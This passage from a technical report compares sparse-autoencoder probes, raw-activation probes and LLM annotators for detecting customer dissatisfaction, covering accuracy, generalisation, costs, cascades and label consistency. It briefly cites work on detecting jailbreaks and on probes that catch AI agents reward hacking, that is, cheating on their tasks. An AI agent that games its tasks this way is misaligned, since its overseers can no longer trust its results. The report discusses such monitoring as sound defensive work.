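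They also flipped up to half of the training labels at random. Because this made some validation labels wrong too, they compared logistic regression on raw activations directly with a single SAE probe that used 128 features. The SAE probe again gave no advantage on average. Goodfire found its SAE probe more robust to mislabelled personal data, but that advantage evidently doesn't extend to every task.

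The SAE probes at first looked better on some very noisy tasks. According to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a summary by the same researchers, those wins appeared when they took the best score on the test data. When they chose the method on validation data, as a practitioner would have to, they could no longer pick the winner reliably. A company would make the same mistake if it tried twenty SAE settings against one raw-activation probe and reported the best test result.

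Newer SAE designs may do better, but the evidence is weak. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Probes trained on features from later designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Giving both probes the same tokens

All those probes used only the last token. Bricken and colleagues had pooled over the whole prompt to detect prompts about biological weapons, and got more encouraging results. They used the middle layer of a small 18-layer model and of Claude 3 Sonnet. With maximum pooling, SAE probes matched or slightly outperformed raw-activation probes on the synthetic test prompts. On prompts written by people, probes on Sonnet's raw activations did slightly better than SAE probes.

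Their raw-activation probe may have been too weak a baseline, because they also took the maximum of each raw activation value across tokens, which works badly. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested pooling on 60 of their tasks. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes beat raw-activation probes 2.2% of the time. This rose to 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use all the tokens, by taking each feature's maximum. It fell to 8.7% once the raw-activation probes could also use attention pooling, so more than half of the apparent gain came from giving the SAE probes more of the text.

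The gains that Gallifant and colleagues report are open to the same objection. They tested pre-trained SAEs on harmful prompts, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and toxic messages. Their SAE probe used features summed over every token, while their raw-activation probe used only the last token. On the toxic messages, the raw-activation probe reached an F1 of 0.80–0.85, about five points below the SAE probe. The choice of tokens could explain that gap, because an insult at the start of a message may have little effect on the last token's activations.

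Gallifant and colleagues also compared the SAE probe with TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. The SAE probe often did better, so the features capture more than vocabulary, but this doesn't show that they do better than the activations they come from. The gains might also come from recording each feature only as present or absent, but Kantamneni and colleagues tried that too and found no significant benefit. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge the conflicting results and suggest that the difference may come from the task or from how each group selected its features.

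For a dissatisfaction monitor, which tokens the probe uses may well matter more than whether it uses SAE features or raw activations. A fair comparison requires a raw-activation probe with learned pooling over the same user turns that the SAE probe uses.

### New kinds of text

A monitor also has to work on conversations that differ from its training data, for example when the shop adds a product or opens in another country. Supporters of SAEs hoped for the biggest advantage here, because a probe built on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn the quirks of one dataset.

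One result of Bricken and colleagues supports this. They translated synthetic test prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and converted some to base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits. The SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96 on these prompts and the raw-activation probe 0.90, a wider gap than on the original versions. In one example, the raw-activation probe classified a student's harmless question about recovering from pneumonia differently when it was rewritten in text-message spelling, while the SAE probe still classed it as harmless. However, this was one topic, and nine-tenths of the SAE's training data was about biology, a share few companies could match with data about complaints.

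Kantamneni and colleagues, by contrast, found that SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations in eight tasks whose test examples differed from the training data. The researchers changed the language, altered the spelling of names, replaced historical figures with cartoon characters or used deliberately difficult versions of the task.

To find out why, they took three tasks where the SAE probes had done badly and had a language model rank eight features by relevance. Removing the least relevant features raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than the probes had lost. Misleading features were therefore only a small part of the problem. More often, a feature with the right meaning stopped activating, as the "living room" feature did on French text. A "customer gives up" feature might fail in the same way on slang that was rare in the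 SAE's training data.

#### Harmful requests in a new disguise

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed their test around this question. Their 4,046 training examples mixed harmful requests with ordinary instructions. They wrapped some of the harmful requests in jailbreaks and turned some harmful texts into harmless tasks, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that the probes had not been trained on.

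A linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new kinds. The SAE probes did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts, though Smith and colleagues had predicted they would do better.

They then trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. If the SAE loses nothing relevant, this probe should match the one trained on the original activation. Its score was within 0.002 of the original probe's on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on new prompts, or 0.039 lower after further training of the SAE on chat data. With a drop of 0.048, a harmless prompt outscores a harmful one in about 1 in 20 random pairs instead of 1 in 1,000. A company that tests only on familiar prompts could miss this loss.

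A probe can recover some of this loss by also using e, the part of the activation that the SAE leaves out. Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on e alone and gave its prediction to the SAE probe as an extra input. This closed the gap wherever the features had done worse than raw activations. Oddly, the classifier on e did about as well by itself as the probes on features and raw activations. Bricken and colleagues guess that the sparsity penalty makes the SAE underestimate every feature's strength, which leaves a faint copy of each feature in e. Adding the prediction makes scores harder to explain, because that input has no readable meaning.

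#### Would a perfect SAE help?

Sam Marks, replying to the DeepMind results, doubts that probes built on a few SAE features would generalise much better even if the SAE split activations perfectly into meaningful parts. If he is right, the DeepMind experiment is weak evidence about how well SAEs represent concepts, though it still counts against using them to build classifiers.

Smith and colleagues had also become less sure of their original reasoning. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and a misleading cue can have a feature as clean as the one for the real signal. For example, if most dissatisfied customers in the training data want refunds, "mentions a refund" and "repeats the request" may both be excellent features. Nothing in the training method makes the probe favor the second, which is the real signal of dissatisfaction.

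Even people who sell these tools discuss why SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations at detection. The notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast with Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of Goodfire, list it as a topic.

### Finding misleading cues in the training data

Named features could be useful even if they don't raise accuracy. In an early version of their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless prompts included questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final tests. They aren't sure they would have noticed the problem without the SAE. The cleaning also helped the raw-activation probe, so its score of 0.999 is partly due to the SAE.

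Kantamneni and colleagues used a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from people's that had a similar flaw. One feature had an AUROC of 0.82 even though it responded mainly to punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones more often in a space.

They then showed that an SAE wasn't necessary to find this. They ran the ordinary logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and the highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation marks too. Anyone with a raw-activation probe can check it the same way, by running it on unrelated conversations and reading the highest-scoring passages. But the probe combines all its evidence into one score, so the top passages tend to show the strongest cue and may hide the second or third. An SAE's features are scored separately, and websites with ready-made feature descriptions make the check quicker.

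Bricken and colleagues compared how well SAE features and raw activations revealed exploitable weaknesses in the probes. The SAE features had pointed to the academic formatting requests that fooled both probes. For the raw activations, they took the individual numbers with the largest weights and read the text on which those numbers were high. This suggested polite phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which changed the verdict on few prompts. The comparison is a little unfair to raw activations because it examined their numbers one at a time, while Kantamneni and colleagues used the whole probe's score.

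Removing a cue can make a classifier look worse on synthetic tests. When Bricken and colleagues deleted the formatting feature and retrained, performance fell on most of the synthetic test sets, because formatting also happened to correlate with the label in several of them. Performance on human-written prompts did not change. A company that removes "mentions a refund" from its probe could see a similar drop on synthetic conversations, so it should judge the change on real ones.

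#### Wrong labels

Features can also reveal labelling errors. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect bad grammar. Many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels were ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with the label on 25% of them. Human checkers in an earlier study had disagreed with 13%, so some of the models' verdicts are probably mistakes.

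Logistic regression on raw activations picked out many of the same sentences. But on the mislabeled sentences, the single feature was more accurate than an SAE probe with 128 features, and both were clearly more accurate than the raw-activation probe. On the whole set with corrected labels, all three did about equally well.

The SAE had learned its features without the labels, so the single feature was less likely to reproduce their mistakes. This could help a company whose labels come from a frontier model that consistently makes the same error, such as treating every change of topic as dissatisfaction. Conversations on which a well-chosen feature and the frontier model disagree would be worth sending to a human reviewer.

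#### Penalising the wrong features

In *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the named features to correct a raw-activation probe. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on Mistral 7B's activations from 711,000 queries, then trained it further on each task's data. A language model summarised each feature from the ten passages that activated it most, then followed written guidelines to judge whether the feature was relevant to the task. Features with a clear meaning but no strong relevance counted as unintended.

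They subtracted the unintended features from the activation and trained the probe on what was left. Subtraction isn't enough by itself, because other features can carry the same information, just as a first name can reveal someone's gender. Training therefore minimised

prediction error + β × Σ_i |w·d_i|

where the sum runs over the unintended features and β sets the strength of the penalty. As w·d_i is the weight that the probe implicitly gives to feature i, the penalty pushes the probe away from every unwanted direction.

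The table compares this method with ordinary training, stopped when the validation score no longer improved, and with the best of five other ways to prevent overfitting. The scores are percentages, measuring F1 for toxic queries and diagnoses, and accuracy for predicting which of two replies people preferred.

| Task | Ordinary training | Best other method | SAE penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic queries | 41.0 | 44.8 | 50.4 |
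| Preferred reply | 69.0 | 71.5 | 72.4 |
| Diagnosis | 63.2 | 65.2 | 68.2 |

The gain on toxic queries is the most relevant to monitoring, because the probe was trained on a different dataset and the test queries came from real users. Subtracting the features without the penalty gave an F1 of 40.8, no better than ordinary training. The gain on diagnosis is uncertain, because the F1 varied by about six points between training runs.

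The absolute scores on toxic queries need some caution. Wu and colleagues state that 7.33% of the 2,853 queries were toxic and that the classifier was 75.6% accurate. With those figures, the F1 for the toxic class could not exceed 38%, even if the classifier had found every toxic query. One of the numbers must be wrong or measure something else, though the ranking of the methods should hold if they were all scored the same way.

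A company could apply this to a probe for dissatisfaction by marking features for product names or couriers as unintended. The probe would keep the information in the raw activations, and the company would use the SAE only in training. However, a language model that judges features by their descriptions can make mistakes. If it marked "says thanks" as irrelevant, the probe would lose a useful sign that a customer was content.

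### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for this mixed record in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*. SAEs do badly on tasks where the concept is already named, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs, because logistic regression or a prompt can target it directly. They do well when nobody knows the concept in advance, such as when researchers want to find out what makes people click on a headline, because they supply thousands of precise candidates to test.

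Unreliable features also do less harm in a search than in a monitor. If a feature misses half of the headlines about protests, researchers can still check separately whether protests attract readers. A monitor that relies on a feature with the same flaw will miss half of the conversations it should flag.

Peng and colleagues draw part of their negative evidence from *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and for steering (pushing a model's output towards a concept). By their account, the detection test used synthetic texts that did or did not contain each of 500 concepts. Four methods beat the SAE at detection, including logistic regression on raw activations and simply asking a model. Prompting and fine-tuning also beat it at steering.

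In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute the steering result, reporting that SAEs can steer almost as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, when a supervised procedure chooses and labels the features. This doesn't bear on the detection result, but it suggests that a poor choice of features can make an SAE look worse than it is. They also found that having very few active features at a time may not be essential for steering, which fits with Kantamneni and colleagues getting better probes from SAEs with more active features.

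The division between known and unknown concepts is useful but slightly oversimplified. Peng and colleagues drew it after the results were known, and one of their two main examples of success is their own earlier work on generating hypotheses. The Rakuten probe beat raw activations even though it detected a known concept. The conference version, *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. Its title no longer advises against acting on known concepts, and Peng and colleagues write only that SAEs "may be less effective" for that purpose.

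A company that wants to find dissatisfied users already knows what it is looking for, which favours a raw-activation probe or a prompt. But it may not know all the ways its users show dissatisfaction, and an SAE could help find them. The company might learn, for example, that users of a writing assistant often paste their original text again without comment after a bad edit.

### Reading single neurons instead

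The case for SAEs depends partly on the belief that a model's own units are too muddled to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged this for neurons, the units inside a layer, as distinct from the numbers in the residual stream. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an old model. With modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

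His preliminary estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, is about 90%, counted in a slightly different unit. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work a real advance but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who worked on the 113-task study, told the Hindustan Times that understanding part of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture.

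If the claim holds up, a company could build a readable probe from the neurons of any open model, without having to find or run an SAE. Bricken and colleagues had called neurons probably the next best tool for finding misleading cues, though less specific and harder to interpret than SAE features. But neither account shows how well neurons work in a classifier. Readable inputs don't guarantee accuracy, since SAE features are readable too and mostly failed to beat raw activations.

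### When to add an SAE for dissatisfaction

A company that wants the most accurate probe should start with raw activations and learned pooling over the user's turns, but it should still run an SAE over the training conversations before settling on that probe. Staff would list the features that differ most between dissatisfied users and the rest, read the passages that activate them, and look for product names, formatting or the tone of machine-written complaints. Smith and colleagues note that this check can use a different model from the one the probe uses, because it is meant to find flaws in the data. A company could therefore inspect its data with a free Gemma SAE and monitor conversations with a model that has no SAE.

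Putting the SAE into the monitor itself makes sense if the people who handle flagged conversations need to see named reasons for each flag and the company will accept a small loss of accuracy in exchange. An SAE probe is also worth trying if many customers write in a language that the sidecar handles poorly, as at Rakuten.

In either case, the company should give both probes the same turns, tune them with equal effort and compare them on held-out real conversations. With 100 conversations with dissatisfied users and 1,900 others, an AUROC near 0.90 has a margin of error of about 0.04. Scoring both probes on the same conversations makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a lead of 0.01 would still be a weak reason to add an SAE.

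## What each method costs

Model annotation costs little to set up, but the company pays for each conversation labeled. A probe takes more work to build and then costs little to run. Which is cheaper overall depends on how many conversations the company has to score and which model would otherwise label them.

For N conversations, model annotation costs

C_annotation = F_a + N × [(T + I) × p_in + O × p_out]

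where T is the number of tokens in an average conversation, I the number in the instructions and O the number in the answer. The prices per token are p_in for text the model reads and p_out for text it writes. The fixed cost F_a covers writing the prompt and paying people to label a test set.

A probe on a sidecar model costs

C_probe = F_p + N × T × (c_sidecar + c_SAE + c_classifier)

where the terms in brackets are the costs per token of running the sidecar, the SAE encoder and the classifier. For a raw-activation probe, c_SAE is zero. F_p also includes a test set, plus training labels, engineering and the SAE itself.

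### Running costs for a million conversations

Suppose a company wants a frontier model to score a million conversations of 1,500 tokens each. This example assumes 500 tokens of instructions and a 20-token answer per conversation, at prices of $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. The model would read 2 billion tokens for $8,000 and write 20 million for $400, for a total of $8,400, or $0.0084 per conversation.

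Prices differ widely between models. *SAGE* (Khoury, Lin and Mishra, 2026), a study of automatic checks on booking and support dialogues, gives OpenAI's list prices from July 2026 for two models released in 2025. GPT-4.1, at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, would do the same job for $4,160. GPT-4.1 mini, at $0.40 and $1.60, would do it for $832.

Discounts could lower these figures. If the provider charged half price for jobs that can wait, the frontier model's bill would fall from $8,400 to $4,200. Some providers also charge less for repeated text because they cache the results of processing it, and every request begins with the same 500 tokens of instructions. If those instructions cost a tenth of the normal price, the bill would be $6,600, or $3,300 with both discounts.

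A 20-token answer leaves no room for reasoning. Having the model write 500 tokens of reasoning before each answer would add $10,000 and more than double the bill. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, paid $0.162 each time Claude Opus 4.7 graded a proof, about 19 times the cost per conversation assumed here. In the same paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human graders on 84% of proofs at both its default and high reasoning settings, but the high setting cost four times as much.

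The sidecar's cost depends on how much arithmetic it does. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, one multiplication and one addition. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a million conversations totaling 1.5 billion tokens take 2 × 8 billion × 1.5 billion = 2.4 × 10^19 operations. If a rented GPU performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $3 an hour, the job takes about 17 hours and costs about $50. Annotation costs $8,400, or 168 times as much.

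This estimate assumes that the company scores its conversations in batches and keeps the GPU busy. To score them as they happen, it would have to rent the GPU around the clock, at $2,160 for a 30-day month. With a million conversations a month, live monitoring would be only about four times cheaper than annotation.

The SAE adds 1.7% to the compute for the sidecar's pass, or less than $1. Its encoder has 32,768 features and multiplies each activation of 4,096 numbers by about 134 million weights. The company can also stop the pass at the layer the SAE reads. Stopping at layer 12 of 32, the layer Goodfire used for Rakuten, would cut the cost from $50 to about $19.

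A very large SAE, with a million features, would add about half as much computation as a full pass through the model. A probe that uses only 128 features may not need the rest of the encoder, since some SAEs allow each feature's strength to be computed separately. But an SAE that keeps only the strongest features on each token has to compute all of them to select the strongest.

A company that hosts its own assistant can read the assistant's activations directly, so it doesn't need the sidecar. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers takes 8,192 operations per token, about a two-millionth of the operations in a pass through an 8-billion-parameter model. Savings as large as the six orders of magnitude that McKenzie and colleagues report can arise this way. The SAE encoder takes nearly 33,000 times as many operations as the probe but would still cost less than $1 for the million conversations.

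### Fixed costs and breaking even

At the price above, a frontier model can label 5,000 training conversations for $42, compared with $5,000 for people paid $1 per conversation. A probe trained on the model's labels will also learn the model's mistakes.

The SAE costs nothing if a free one works with the sidecar. Training a new one takes little computing at this size. Running a billion tokens through the sidecar to collect activations would cost about $33 on the same assumptions, and training the SAE on them would add roughly a tenth. Developers often use several billion tokens and try several settings, which would raise the cost, but their salaries would probably still cost more than the GPUs.

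Engineering is likely to be the largest cost. Companies usually run models on software built to return text quickly, and extracting activations can require changing it. Goodfire's engineers modified a copy of such software to collect 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, according to the company's *interpretability infra at frontier scale*. A small sidecar is much easier to handle, but someone still has to host it, update it and check that it works.

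The probe pays for itself after

N* = (F_p − F_a) / (c_a − c_p)

conversations, where c_a and c_p are the running costs per conversation of annotation and the probe. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses a similar formula for probes that stop an AI agent's run early when it looks likely to fail. It also points out that a company with existing logs pays only for extracting the activations and fitting the probe, and that a monitor which costs as much to run as it saves will never pay for itself.

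If building the probe costs $10,000 more than writing a prompt, the break-even volume N* is about 1.2 million conversations compared with the frontier model, at $0.0084 per conversation, and about 12.8 million compared with GPT-4.1 mini. A company with 100,000 conversations a year would need about 12 years to recover the extra cost in the first case and about 128 years in the second.

Probes compare much better on cost when a company wants to track many properties. Putting instructions for 20 properties in a single prompt and requesting 20 answers would cost about $54,000 per million conversations before discounts. One pass of the sidecar serves all 20 probes, so their running cost stays near $50, though each probe still needs its own labels. *GateWatch* (2026) describes a system for running many probes beside a model without computing complete SAE feature vectors, and stress-tests it with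 1,000 probes at once.

### Published savings

Goodfire reported that its SAE probe for Rakuten was 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1. The range is wide because the savings depend on which model the probe is compared with. Likewise, the sidecar in the worked example is 168 times cheaper than the frontier model but only 17 times cheaper than GPT-4.1 mini. Goodfire notes that raw-activation probes save as much.

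*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studies the cheaper arrangement, applying a probe to the assistant's own activations to detect prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. Anthropic's earlier system, Constitutional Classifiers, used separate models for this. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to check the inputs to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised running costs by about 25%.

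Researchers trained several monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. One was a linear probe on raw activations that scored every token, took a running average in which the newest token counted for half, and kept the highest value. It was more accurate than a separate classifier that needed 2% of the main model's computing and less accurate than one that needed 9%. A probe on the average of all the activations did worse than the smallest classifier, which needed 0.6%, so a poor way of combining tokens can cancel the benefit of a probe that needs little computing.

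Retraining a copy of the main model's last layer worked better still, and was slightly more accurate than a separate classifier that needed 25% as much computing as the main model. Cunningham and colleagues put the added computing at about 0.1% for the running-average probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer, but both figures are only illustrative, because publishing the true ones would reveal confidential details of the model. They also didn't test the monitors against attackers who knew about them. That omission matters a great deal when monitoring for weapons, but much less for dissatisfaction, since few customers try to hide it. Booth says Anthropic now uses probes as guardrails.

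Goodfire has since moved to larger monitoring jobs. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that monitor AI agents for cheating in real time, and calls using a second language model as the judge slow and prohibitively expensive. Unlike the Rakuten probe, which used SAE features, these probes are based on a direction in activation space that Goodfire found by comparing average activations on simple synthetic code examples.

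Goodfire cites an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. If each were as short as the conversations in the worked example, annotating them would cost about $4 million and running a sidecar would cost about $24,000. At that volume, the cost of building a probe hardly matters. Agents' transcripts can run to millions of tokens, so the real gap would be wider.

### Cheaper models that read the text

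The probe costs less than a frontier model mostly because it runs on a much smaller model, and reading activations adds a smaller saving. The same 8-billion-parameter sidecar could read each conversation with the instructions and answer in text for about $70, compared with $50 for the probe. Prompting Llama 3.1 8B worked badly at Rakuten, but small models that read the text can do well when they are trained for the task or are a little larger.

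In Grayzel's study of proof grading, the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass or fail decision on 87.5% of 200 proofs, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 85.5%. GPT-OSS-120B cost $0.0016 per proof, about one-hundredth as much as Opus. Its small lead may be luck, since it averaged 85.1% over four runs, but Grayzel could rule out that it was more than 5 points worse. Another cheap model, Gemma-4-31B, was clearly worse than both frontier models he tested, so a company can't assume that any cheap model will be accurate enough.

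The graders also had a correct solution to compare each proof with. Grayzel cites related work in which cheap models without one trailed the frontier models by about 10% in accuracy. There is no such solution for judging whether a customer was dissatisfied, although a detailed written definition might partly substitute for one.

Khoury and colleagues' system uses no paid models. It compares the record of a booking before and after each turn, using fixed rules and two small text encoders to find errors such as a confirmed booking for the wrong city. Its F1 was 0.86 to 0.93 on four test sets, and none of the GPT-4.1 judges did significantly better. A judge that answered six times per turn cost $4.70 to $8.00 per 1,000 turns. At that rate, a five-turn conversation would cost 2.4 to 4 cents, three to five times the figure in the worked example.

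Khoury and colleagues inserted the booking errors themselves, and their rules check directly for some of those kinds of error, which helps explain the high scores. A shop could still use the same idea. In the parcel chat, the order record would show that the customer had asked for a new address and that the address never changed. Checking for this would detect the failed task without a language model, but it would miss customers who were annoyed for other reasons.

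A fine-tuned text classifier is probably the strongest competitor on price. Khoury and colleagues used, among other encoders, a version of DeBERTa with about 184 million parameters, roughly 1/43 the size of the sidecar. Running it on a million conversations would cost little more than $1. At Rakuten, a fine-tuned DeBERTa matched or beat the SAE probe. However, it may have to process long conversations in pieces, and each new property requires further training or another model.

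The table gives running costs for the million conversations, all calculated from the assumptions above and without discounts.

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Frontier model at $4 and $20 | $8,400 |
| GPT-4.1 | $4,160 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $832 |
| Prompted 8-billion-parameter model | about $70 |
| SAE probe on a sidecar | about $51 |
| Raw-activation probe on a sidecar | about $50 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | about $1 |
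| SAE probe on the assistant's own activations | under $1 |

The cost differences in the lower half of the table are too small to determine which method to use. A company that would save $20 by choosing a probe over a prompted small model should choose whichever is more accurate or easier to maintain. One comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post about choosing goals for interpretability research, recommends a language model over a probe for most classification tasks, but grants that probes are sometimes better.

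### Annotating a sample

Many questions about dissatisfaction don't require a label for every conversation. If a company wants to know what share of its users are dissatisfied, it can annotate a random sample. To estimate a rate r within a margin m, with 95% confidence, it needs about

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / m²

conversations. For a rate of 5% and a margin of half a percentage point, n is about 7,300, and annotating them with the frontier model costs about $61. That is close to the $50 for running the probe on all million conversations, and the company doesn't have to build anything. The number hardly depends on whether the company has a million conversations or a hundred million.

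A probe that scores every conversation can still give a worse estimate than a frontier model that annotates a sample. The monitor in the earlier table flagged 8% of conversations when only 5% had a dissatisfied user. To correct for this, the company would have to measure the monitor's errors on a labelled sample. A frontier model's mistakes also distort its estimate, and annotating more conversations doesn't remove that distortion.

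Sampling gets more expensive as the questions become more detailed. Estimating the rate separately for 50 products, each as precisely as before, takes about 365,000 annotations and costs about $3,070. A company also can't use sampling to find out which customers to call back, except for the few in the sample. A probe's low running cost is therefore most useful when the company wants to act on individual conversations, follow many small groups or find something very rare.

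### Sending only flagged conversations to a frontier model

A company that does need every conversation scored can combine the methods in a cascade. The probe scores everything, and the frontier model reads only what the probe flags. If a share f of the conversations goes on to the second stage, the running cost per conversation is

c = c_probe + f × c_annotation

If the probe catches 80% of the dissatisfied users and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it flags 8.75% of the million conversations. The frontier model then reads those 87,500 conversations for $735, which brings the total to about $785 with the sidecar. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar saving, more than tenfold, when a probe or a retrained last layer screened prompts for their largest classifier, with no significant loss of accuracy.

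The frontier model can remove many of the 47,500 false flags, but it never receives the conversations of the 10,000 dissatisfied users the probe missed. The cascade therefore can't find more than 80% of dissatisfied users, however accurate the frontier model is. If the frontier model recognises 90% of the dissatisfied users the probe flags, the cascade finds 72%. Lowering the probe's threshold until 20% of conversations reach the frontier model would raise the total cost to about $1,730 and catch some of the missed users. The probe might still miss those whose messages barely affect its score, such as a customer who writes "SHORTER".

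Cunningham and colleagues often found settings at which the cascade was slightly more accurate than the large classifier alone. They think this is because the two made different mistakes, so the probe screened out harmless prompts that the large classifier would have flagged. This benefit disappears if both stages make the same mistakes, a danger named in the subtitle of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), "Cheaper, Faster, and Wrong in the Same Places". That study also tests cascades, but their thresholds were chosen with the correct answers already known, which makes the cascades look better than they would be in use.

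The first stage can use simple text patterns instead of a probe. In *StepShield* (2026), which monitors AI agents for harmful actions, such patterns classified 74.2% of the steps as safe or harmful, and only the uncertain ones went to GPT-4.1 mini, at $0.0003 per step. A dissatisfaction monitor could likewise accept the probe's highest scores without checking them with a language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* mentions cascades made entirely of probes, in which each stage is more complex and more expensive than the one before.

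The cascade costs $785, almost as much as the $832 it costs to annotate all one million conversations with GPT-4.1 mini. Using GPT-4.1 mini also covers every conversation without the need to build a probe. The cascade is the better choice only if the frontier model is enough more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini on the flagged conversations to make up for the users the probe misses.

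## How consistent each method's labels are

A company that tracks dissatisfaction from month to month needs labels that change only when its customers' experience changes. The parcel chat should get the same label if the company runs the monitor again, if the customer types "the order" instead of "The ORDER", or if an employee tidies up the annotation prompt without changing its meaning. The label should also stay the same after an update to the model that produces it, and the same complaint in French should get the same label.

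An SAE probe almost always gives the same label when it is rerun on the same conversation. The two methods are closer in how consistent their labels are when conversations are reworded, when models are updated, and across different groups of customers. Part of the probe's advantage comes from running on a model that never changes, and a company can keep an annotator model fixed too.

### Why 94% agreement can be poor

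Suppose a company annotates 10,000 conversations twice, each run marks 5% of them as dissatisfied, and the two runs agree on 94%. As before, chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is

κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

The counts show why it is so low.

| | Run 2: dissatisfied | Run 2: no evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: dissatisfied | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Run 1: no evidence | 300 | 9,200 | 9,500 |
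| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The second run flags only 200 of the 500 conversations that the first run flagged. The measured dissatisfaction rate is exactly 5% in both runs, so a monthly chart would look steady, but a team that calls back flagged customers would mostly call different people after the second run.

*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) compares labels from three different models rather than from repeated runs of one model. The models agreed on a high percentage of answers for one label because all three marked almost every answer "false". Kappa averaged only 0.118 across the labels.

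### Running the same annotation twice

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, favouring the more probable ones. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable token.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models which of two replies was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions. At the default temperature, 13.6% of the answers differed from the model's most common answer to that question. At temperature 0, this fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining variation probably comes from rounding differences on the provider's servers, which can change one token and then everything the model writes after it.

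Yagubyan chose pairs of replies that were close in quality, so most customer chats should be easier to label. On 14 of the questions, an average of 2.9% of answers differed from the most common one. On the other 15, the average was 23.6%. Taking a majority vote helps, but it took 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. Eleven runs would raise the cost of labeling a million conversations from $8,400 to $92,400.

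Labels look more consistent in larger repeat tests on ordinary labelling. Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, ran an open 20-billion-parameter model twice on about 15,000 child welfare records. For 99.1% of records, the two runs agreed on whether there was a substance problem. For particular substances, they agreed on 92.1–97.1% of records. Perron and colleagues give no kappa for these repeats, and it would depend heavily on how many records mention each substance. The 92.1% agreement on stimulants would mean a kappa of 0.84 if half the records mentioned stimulants, but only 0.17 if 5% did.

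In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5, a recent commercial model from Anthropic, labelled news texts as included in a concept, excluded from it or impossible to decide. On a second run, it reproduced 91.8% of 182 labels. It changed 5.0% of the labels about protests and 12.2% of those about assassinations. The sample is small, and the researchers deliberately included borderline texts.

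They also sent Sonnet up to 50 texts at a time, which made it tend to give a whole batch the same label when the task was to spot fake news from single sentences. When they repeated one batch, all 50 labels changed from "impossible to decide" to "excluded". The shuffling test by Jiang and colleagues showed a similar weakness, even at temperature 0. A company shouldn't put many conversations into one prompt to avoid paying for the same instructions repeatedly, especially if its provider already discounts repeated text.

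How consistently a model labels the same text also depends on how subjective the question is. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), three open models each graded the same chat replies three times, and the most consistent one gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) reports moderate to substantial agreement between five runs of labeling unhealthy patterns of thinking. GPT-4 was more consistent there than GPT-4o, so a newer model won't necessarily be an improvement in this respect.

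Average scores vary much less between runs than individual labels do. When *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark, used GPT-4o mini to score the same samples ten times, the 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. Random variation between runs is therefore a small problem when estimating the overall dissatisfaction rate but a larger one when deciding which customers to contact.

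### Rewording the instructions

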